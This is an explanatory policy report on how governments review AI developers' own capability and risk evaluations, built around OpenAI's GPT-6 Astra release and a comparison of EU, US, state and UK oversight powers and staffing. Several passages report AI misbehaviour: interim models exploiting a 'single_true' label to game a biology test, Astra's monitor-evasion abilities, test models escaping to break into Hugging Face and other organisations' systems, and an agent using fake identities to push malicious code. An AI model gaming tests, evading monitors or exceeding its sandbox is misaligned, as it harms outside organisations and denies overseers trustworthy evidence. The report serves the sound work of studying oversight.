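# Government review of AI developers' own capability and risk evaluations

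## What is a developer's self-assessment, and how can a government review it?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their own models before releasing them. They measure what a model can do, judge what harm it could cause, choose safeguards and write up the results. A developer's self-assessment consists of its own tests of a model's capabilities and its judgement of the risks.

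Governments now receive some of these assessments, and a few have set up organisations to check them or to test the models directly. The European Commission has the AI Office, and the United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US Commerce Department has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. In this report, a review body is a government organisation that receives or checks self-assessments. Whether a review body can tell a sound self-assessment from a weak one depends partly on what the assessment contains, which is easiest to see in a single case.

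### One model from training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its account of the model's hacking ability starts from its safety framework, which it wrote more than a year earlier. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability (biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the automation of AI research) and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" threshold in hacking needs safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. A model is Critical in hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets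 given only a general goal.

Even this definition requires judgement, because it puts no number on "many" and doesn't say what counts as "hardened". The problem is common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and they graded written commitments, which can differ from what a company does.

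The capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, comes next. ExploitBench, one of the tests OpenAI ran on Astra, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, the patch that fixed the flaw and ordinary debugging tools, and must build an attack. Software checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any command the attacker chooses. The model has five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks for it if one succeeds completely.

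Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned that the score may be inflated, because the model had probably seen old flaws of this kind in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different one and broke in through that instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company responded by building a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

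OpenAI's own security experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating-system kernel in a laboratory, supervising for safety but giving no hints. They ran the model at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 sub-agents. Choices like these are part of elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, for example by giving it tools, better prompts or extra training. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. It broke into the kernel in less than 12 hours.

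OpenAI concluded that this evidence amounted to "many hardened real-world critical systems". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which a reader could take as a reason to doubt the rating. Under OpenAI's framework, test scores are only indicative, and the decision rests on "holistic judgment". OpenAI chose the more cautious rating here, but the same latitude would let a developer choose a lower one.

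Developers sometimes have discretion over how a test is scored. The biological assessment in the same system card included a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63% on the answers it gave and 90% if its refusals counted as correct. OpenAI counted them as correct, which put the model over the threshold.

As safeguards, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added separate software that watches conversations and blocks dangerous answers, and limited the most sensitive hacking abilities to vetted users. It also added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. With the other layers switched off, the model refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Four private firms tried to break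 the full set of protections, and none found a trick that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

OpenAI used all this to make its risk assessment, which argues from test results, safeguards and expected use to a conclusion about how likely and how severe harm is. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which its framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

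In 2025 OpenAI committed to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It had paused some frontier training for two weeks after an incident in July, when another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then resumed smaller runs and held back some larger ones until 28 August. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework, which it had said in 2025 it expected to do before any model became Critical. Whether a partial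 pause satisfies a rule worded "halt further development" is open to interpretation, and OpenAI both wrote and interpreted the rule.

Developers document their assessments in internal and public versions. Under its framework, OpenAI compiles a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report for its advisory group. It also publishes a system card, which for Astra summarizes the Safeguards Report but omits details that could help attackers. In a model report, a developer describes its evaluations, risk assessment and safeguards for one model to a regulator. This report can contain more than the public system card, but the developer still writes it.

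Self-assessment no longer happens only at the end of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. It has held back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more work.

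### Three depths of review

A review body can examine such a chain at three depths. The first is document review, which means judging the self-assessment from what the developer has written. A reader of the Astra card could notice that the perfect score comes with a warning about contamination, or ask how the Critical rating fits with Irregular's result on fully hardened targets. But the reader relies on OpenAI to have included the warning.

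In a spot check, the reviewer verifies particular claims by examining raw data or logs, questioning staff, or repeating selected tests. The card contains an example of a problem that the logs revealed and the score did not show. In one biology test, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had inferred from the phrase "single_true" in a label in the test software that exactly one answer was right.

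Re-testing goes furthest, because the government, or experts it appoints, runs its own evaluations on the model. UK AISI did this for one aspect of Astra: whether people could rely on the model's written reasoning to notice misbehaviour. It ran four tests and found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, could not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps, and noted that a lack of time had limited the depth of its analysis. A re-test can therefore be shallower than a good spot check, but it adds evidence that the developer did not produce.

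### Who does which part of the work

An audit can also be divided into three tasks: developing it (deciding what to test and how), collecting the evidence, and judging the evidence (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024, *Public vs Private Bodies*). The three depths of review differ mainly in how many of these tasks the government takes on. In document review, it only judges the evidence. In a spot check, it also collects some of the evidence, and in re-testing, it collects its own and may also design the tests.

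For Astra's hacking ability, the tasks fell out as follows in OpenAI's account.

| Task | OpenAI | Private evaluator | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop the test | Chose four public benchmarks, built two more, designed the expert trials | Irregular supplied three sets of challenges | None in the chapter on hacking ability |
| Collect the evidence | Ran the benchmarks and the browser and kernel trials | Irregular ran its own challenges | None in that chapter; UK AISI tested monitoring only |
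| Judge the evidence | Applied the threshold and decided on release | Irregular reported results | None on the threshold or the release |

In the table, Irregular is an outside auditor, a private or non-profit organisation that checks a developer's claims and is neither a developer nor part of government. Outside auditors contribute to the first two tasks. The developer alone carried out the last task, deciding whether to release the model.

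Stein and colleagues would divide the work differently. They compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields including aviation, telecommunications and finance. Public bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risk was uncertain and outsiders could be harmed. In aviation, the public body is heavily involved in collecting evidence, judging it and checking the auditors. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. They think advanced AI is more like aviation on these measures, so they want governments directly involved in safety-critical model tests, especially those that require a look inside the model or its safeguards. Private firms under public oversight could check company governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access.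 The study did not measure whether the regimes with more public involvement caught more problems.

### What the developer knows and the reviewer does not

The underlying difficulty is information asymmetry, in which one party knows things that matter to another party, who cannot easily find them out. Stein and colleagues write that an auditor has to get information that the audited company controls and then verify the company's claims about it.

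In AI, the gap has several sources. OpenAI's staff could read Astra's private reasoning and run a version of the model that does not refuse requests, which ordinary users cannot do. They also chose the tests. For Astra, they dropped two hacking tests used for earlier models because the tests had become too easy for recent models, and replaced a third with newer tests and expert trials. These changes are reasonable, but a reviewer who sees only the current list has trouble judging whether it is the right one. The developer also gains revenue and a stronger competitive position from release, while much of the damage from a mistaken assessment would fall on other people. Even an honest team may stop looking for problems sooner if it expects its model to pass.

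### Relying on the developer: for and against

There is a serious case for leaving most of the evaluation work to developers. They understand their models best and own the computing power. One measured part of OpenAI's automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards took roughly 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computation used by the attacking models. Developers also work fast. Astra was released 27 days after the announcement that it might be Critical. A government that wanted to repeat the main tests in that time would need the hardware, specialists and secure access ready in advance, at public expense. Otherwise the release would be delayed, and so would the model's benefits, which for Astra include helping defenders find and repair flaws in their own software.

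The Astra case also shows that a self-assessment can be candid. OpenAI gave its own model the worst rating on its scale, questioned its own perfect score and published the Irregular finding that does not fit easily with its conclusion.

However, outsiders see only what a developer chooses to publish, not the tests it ran and left out or never ran. Stein and colleagues cite research in which private auditors with conflicts of interest produced poor audits, and a developer assessing its own product has a stronger conflict than any hired auditor. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" to reserve discretion over major steps such as pausing development, which leaves a regulator little to hold a company to. Self-assessments can also contain honest mistakes. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected a set of health scores in the system card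 because it had misconfigured the test.

Supporters of self-regulation and supporters of government oversight disagree less than they appear to. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early case for government involvement whose contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to be enough. It recommended thorough risk assessments before release, scrutiny by external experts and some public means of enforcing standards, but also warned against rules that stifle innovation. Few people propose that governments should do all the testing. The remaining disagreement is over how much checking a developer's work needs, which depends on what the checker can see.

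Relying on developers' own assessments makes sense if the review body can recognise a weak one. Developers then do the expensive work, knowing that a competent reviewer will read the result. A review body that cannot tell careful reports from careless ones will treat them alike, so a company gains nothing from the regulator by spending an extra month on testing.

In the browser trial, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours. If OpenAI had ended the run after a day, it could have truthfully reported that its experts had directed the model to attack a hardened browser and that the model had not broken in. A reviewer would need to know enough about such attacks to ask why the run stopped at 24 hours, and would need to be able to get an answer.

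## What can each government body demand, and who can overrule it?

If OpenAI had stopped its browser trial after 24 hours, the European Commission could now demand an explanation and fine the company for a misleading answer. CAISI and UK AISI could ask for one too, but OpenAI would be free to ignore them. This difference is mostly legal, and the Commission has had its powers over AI models only since 2 August 2026.

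### The European Union

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must notify the Commission. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

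These duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office received documents from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. In its guidance, the Commission says it prefers to try these talks first and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

Most leading developers meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has the same legal duties. It must show in some other way that it meets them, and can expect more questions.

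The Code's safety and security chapter requires a model report. In it, a developer must describe its evaluations and safeguards, how it expects people to use the model, and how it identified and analysed each systemic risk. The developer must also justify its decision to go ahead by explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, what safety margin it has left, and what would invalidate that justification. The developer must include any reports from outside evaluators or explain why it used none.

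One provision goes beyond document review by requiring the developer to supply, for each relevant evaluation, at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model received and produced. These samples could expose a problem like the "single_true" label in Astra's biology test. However, five samples would cover only about 2% of a test with 226 challenges, as many as Irregular gave Astra, and the developer draws the samples.

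The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the EU market, and the developer must update it as the model or its risks change. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so a developer can submit it and release the model on the same day. If the AI Office objects, people will usually already be using the model.

#### Article 91: documents and information

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand the documentation that a developer must keep and any further information it needs to judge compliance. That information can include material the developer did not include in its model report, such as evaluation logs.

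Sources disagree about the penalty for refusing. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million. Article 101(1), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to comply with an Article 91 request or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, the lower figures come from the Act's rules on AI systems, the products built on top of models.

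In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. For AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, the AI Office can now enter business premises in the EU, copy records and ask staff for explanations on the spot. The Act gives it no such power for the models themselves. AI Office staff could in principle question OpenAI employees in an EU office about a product, but to learn how the company assessed the underlying model, they have to write to the company or test the model.

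#### Article 92: testing the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance. It can also do this to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. To justify an evaluation on the first ground, someone has to notice that the developer's answers are inadequate, and a weak review body would lack the skill to do that.

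On paper, the European Commission has very broad access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can require every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can ask for the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine the model's behaviour), its source code and the infrastructure it runs on. It can inspect and change the state of the system during a test, and set minimum speeds so that a developer cannot obstruct an evaluation with a slow connection.

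The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could read the government's test questions and train its next model to pass them, and the tests would lose their value as independent evidence.

When assessing whether an outside expert is independent, the Commission must consider any contract the expert had with the developer or any other model provider in at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management or staff. Such a contract does not automatically exclude the expert. Developers can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides.

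Before August the Commission had none of these powers. By May 2026 it had met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, without getting access to it. OpenAI had volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that EU regulators depended on companies' goodwill. The law has since changed, but a right to test a model is of little use without a secure place to test it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was still building its own test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

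#### Articles 93 and 101: orders and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties or add safeguards. In serious cases, it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and if the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

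The implementing regulation also provides a faster route. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and has preliminary evidence of a breach, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This is the closest thing in EU law to a power to stop a release, though the Commission would need to know about the problem in time.

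Before fining a developer under Article 101, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The developer can see the documents the findings cite, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see more of the file under confidentiality terms. Christoph estimates that the 3% ceiling on fines would be over €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent.

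The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which takes the formal decisions, and the commissioners must also consider trade and foreign policy. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report that relays Bloomberg, notes that investigating OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with President Trump, who accuses the EU of targeting American firms with its technology laws.

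### The first requests, August to December 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August. The Mondaq commentary dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, was already reporting the requests on 26 August, which fits Mätzler's date and rules out the later one. The error may have arisen because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, posted about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August.

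More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received letters. Some concerned copyright and summaries of training data, and the others covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the questions also covered what access developers gave external evaluators and what they did with the evaluators' advice. These questions are useful for judging a self-assessment, because a developer can truthfully report that it hired outside testers even if it gave them little time or ignored their findings.

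According to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, the Commission did not name the recipients, and a spokesman called the letters "simple" requests for information. Under the rules for AI systems, a company may legally leave a simple request unanswered, but any answer it gives must be correct. It is less clear whether the same distinction holds for models. Article 101(1) attaches its fines to any Article 91 request, without an exception for simple ones, so a developer that ignored the letter would be taking a considerable legal risk. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in Lisbon in November that every company had replied and that the AI Office was analysing the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

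By then the Commission had more specific questions about security incidents during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their own models. The July break-in at Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models escaped from a test of hacking ability to look for its solutions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The Commission wrote to both companies in October and again on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which models caused them, whether they affected Europe and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

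Virkkunen said the Commission sent the second letter because it still lacked a full picture, even though both companies had filed the incident reports that the Act requires. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. The Commission can use Article 91 to force a developer to hand over what it knows, but not to get a record of an event that nobody at the company has noticed. Anthropic found its three cases only after it went looking.

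The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies. Some lawyers think it doesn't, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk. No court has ruled on either reading of the Act. A narrow reading would put much of a developer's laboratory work, including the capability evaluations on which the later model report rests, out of the Commission's reach until release.

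According to Bloomberg, the Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Christoph uses the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but fined no platform in the first year.

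### The US federal government

CAISI can't issue any of these orders. It is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, which is not a regulator, and it tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI can't penalise a company for declining to share a model or withholding a document.

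President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to create a more structured but still voluntary process, including classified benchmarking, through which developers can offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before public release. Executive orders instruct federal agencies, and a president can revoke them at any time. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta met White House officials about the resulting framework on 4 August. The framework exempts models whose weights anyone can download, though officials said they might include such models once they reach the frontier. The White House has kept the testing criteria private.

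There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because publishing a test of hacking or weapons knowledge would let both developers and attackers see what the government is looking for. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the review is demanding. They can't judge it from the results either, because CAISI stopped publishing its reports in June. Before then it had published some of its evaluations, including one in 2025 of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

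CAISSI formally reports to the Commerce Secretary, but the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it also has an informal line to the White House. That line might help warnings reach people who can act on them. It might equally let officials with an interest in a company's success or failure influence technical findings, and without published reports, outsiders could not tell.

Washington can probably obtain more than it can legally compel. Wright describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as the first frontier model to go through a customer-by-customer government review before its public release, which is a good deal of control for a system with no legal force. Companies have reasons to cooperate with a government that buys their products and could regulate them, but they will cooperate only as long as those reasons last.

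The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 adds further controls, including a role for outside auditors, but no body can enforce it. A developer that broke its terms would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure. On the same day, opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have made government reviews mandatory.

### California and New York

The binding American rules on self-assessment come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It has stricter requirements for those that also have annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. When these large developers release a new model above the threshold, they must also publish a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessment, its results, and how far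 outside evaluators were involved.

The company publishes most of this on its website, but may first remove trade secrets and security details. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. All covered developers report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

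The office receives these documents but has no power under SB 53 to test a model. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To win such a case, the state would have to show that a statement was false, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, and because the state has no test facilities, these employees may be the most likely source of that evidence.

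New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has followed the Californian approach since it was amended in early 2026. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, the Act does not give the state a right to re-test a model.

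Congress could override both laws with a federal statute, and in December 2025 the Trump administration set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several states were already investigating this year's incidents.

### Which models do the rules cover?

All these laws rely, at least at first, on the amount of computation used in training, because it is a number that a developer can estimate before knowing what a model will be able to do. That number has become a poor guide to capability. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier.

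If a developer with large revenues trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and later releases a better one that took 0.8 × 10²⁶, SB 53 still treats the company as a large frontier developer that must publish and follow a framework. But the law requires a release report only for models above its compute threshold, so the company can release the more capable model without one. Anthropic and its competitors publish system cards anyway, though the card for such a model is voluntary and the company could shorten or drop it.

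The same model would be eight times over the EU's threshold. Kaplan's statement gives only an upper limit, so it does not show whether every recent Claude model exceeds 10²⁵ operations, but the EU threshold clearly covers more models. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. It indicates in its published answers about AI agents that a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can be enough.

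A regulator would struggle to verify that a model had crossed a compute threshold, because the computation happens in data centres that the developer owns or rents. Outside researchers can estimate it from the number of chips, the length of training and the price of the finished model, but Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. A regulator that relied on them would pursue companies whose models were below the threshold. If a company undercounted, the regulator would have no trustworthy figure to contradict it. Counting also requires deciding what to include. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, so a developer has to add up work that different teams may have done over many months.

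The EU's system starts from the developer's own notification for the same reason. In November, three policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, organised an open letter to EU leaders, with supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter, which Uuk summarises, complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' self-declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about both computation and evaluation results. The Commission can demand training records under Article 91 and fine a developer for falsifying them, but it has to suspect a particular model first. Designation by capability has a similar weakness, because it is harder for a model that a company uses only internally than for a public one, where everyone can see what the model does.

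### The United Kingdom

UK AISI has less legal power than any of the state bodies, but for much of 2026 it had better access to models than the Commission. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models by agreement with their developers. No statute requires a company to give it a model, answer its questions or wait for its findings.

The agreements have nevertheless led to tests. UK AISI had already tested Mythos directly by May, when the Commission was still negotiating over the model. UK AISI can also get deeper access than a customer. Wright recounts that in July it ran hacking evaluations on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the filters that normally detect and block such activity switched off.

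During those evaluations, agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities and tried to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. UK AISI's security team noticed the traffic and contained it within about an hour, and the institute published a report on the failure on 4 August. A government that re-tests models takes on some of the same risks as developers, so the Commission has reason to be careful about how quickly it starts.

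Because UK AISI's access depends on agreement, the developer can influence which version the institute tests, when it arrives and for how long. A shortage of time had already limited the institute's analysis of Astra. If UK AISI pressed too hard, a company could share less with it next time. Nothing in these cases suggests that the institute softened a finding for this reason, but it has no legal recourse if a developer stops cooperating. It can warn ministers, who would need other powers or a new law to stop a release.

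### The powers compared

| Body | Power to demand documents | Power to re-test | Power to act | Duty to publish | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Yes, with fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes, with access up to the level of the developer's staff | Can require safeguards, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines | Must list models with systemic risk, but need not publish its reviews | Court of Justice; Parliament and Council by changing the law |
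| CAISSI (US) | No | Only if the developer agrees | No | None; public reports stopped in June 2026 | Commerce Secretary and President |
| California: Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Receives incident reports and risk summaries that the law requires | No | Attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation | Yearly anonymised summary of incidents from 2027 | Courts; state legislature; Congress |
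| New York: Department of Financial Services office and attorney general (from January 2027) | Receives incident reports and other filings that the law requires | No | Attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yearly report by the new office | Courts; state legislature; Congress |
| UK AISI | No | Only if the developer agrees | No | None; publishes by choice | Ministers |

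## Do the review bodies have enough staff for the work?

The European Commission has only about 40 people in Brussels working on the safety of the most capable AI models, although it can demand almost anything a reviewer might want to see. UK AISI has several times as many staff, but it has to ask developers for access.

### The EU's AI Office

Counts of the AI Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because some cover the whole office and others only its AI safety unit, which evaluates the most capable models. Before enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 people and the safety unit more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*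 (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit in late July, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40 from late September. A few vacancies could explain these small differences, and 40 is a reasonable estimate for the unit.

The total for the whole office is less certain. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put it at about 125 in October 2026, lower than the number Virkkunen gave several months before. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* had already reported more than 125 in autumn 2025, so the October figure may be out of date. Virkkunen had a reason to give a high number, but she gave it in a formal reply to parliament.

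On 31 July, two days before the new powers took effect, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the office to monitor AI companies. If all of them had joined the safety unit, it would have had nearly 80 staff by September, about twice as many as the New York Times found. Some may not have started, or may work in other units. The report may also have wrongly described the existing safety unit, which is almost the same size, as new staff.

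These people do more than read model reports. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office also supervises products that developers build on their own models, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It is still working through the replies to its August letters. Transformer counted well over 100 separate responsibilities.

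The office has also struggled to hire. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. But Stein and colleagues found average salaries for a deep-learning engineer of $150,000 and $182,000 on two websites in 2024, and Transformer notes that technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small and that many of these people move to the United States, London or Paris.

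When Transformer wrote, the safety unit had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. At least two employees had left for UK AISI that year, though the office had also recruited researchers from Oxford, Google and UK AISI. It planned to hire 35 more people by the end of 2025, which would have taken it to about 160. Virkkunen's figure of "more than 140" in 2026 suggests it fell well short.

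The Commission can draw on outside help. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), the Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts in areas such as advanced AI, engineering and technical auditing, who serve two-year terms. They advise on how to classify and evaluate models. If each gave the Commission one day a month, the panel would add the equivalent of about three full-time employees. Its members may know things the unit doesn't, but they can't supply many hours. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the office.

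More staff would not fix every delay. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US imposed export controls on the model. An EU official conceded that this could happen again.

### The American and British bodies

CAISI has the least money of the three. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its funding for fiscal year 2026 at $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the year's total at about $15 million. The higher figure includes part of a $10 million loan that the centre is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology.

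Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes the $10 million as about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies a budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer writes that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which comes to a little under $90 million using the $15 million figure. The two reports therefore roughly agree.

Transformer reports only that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. UK AISI said in August 2025 that it employed about 250 people, around 90 of them technical. If it was still that size in July 2026, CAISI had fewer than 84 staff, and if it had grown to 300, CAISI had fewer than 100. CAISI's funding suggests a smaller number. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits and overheads, $15 million would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing.

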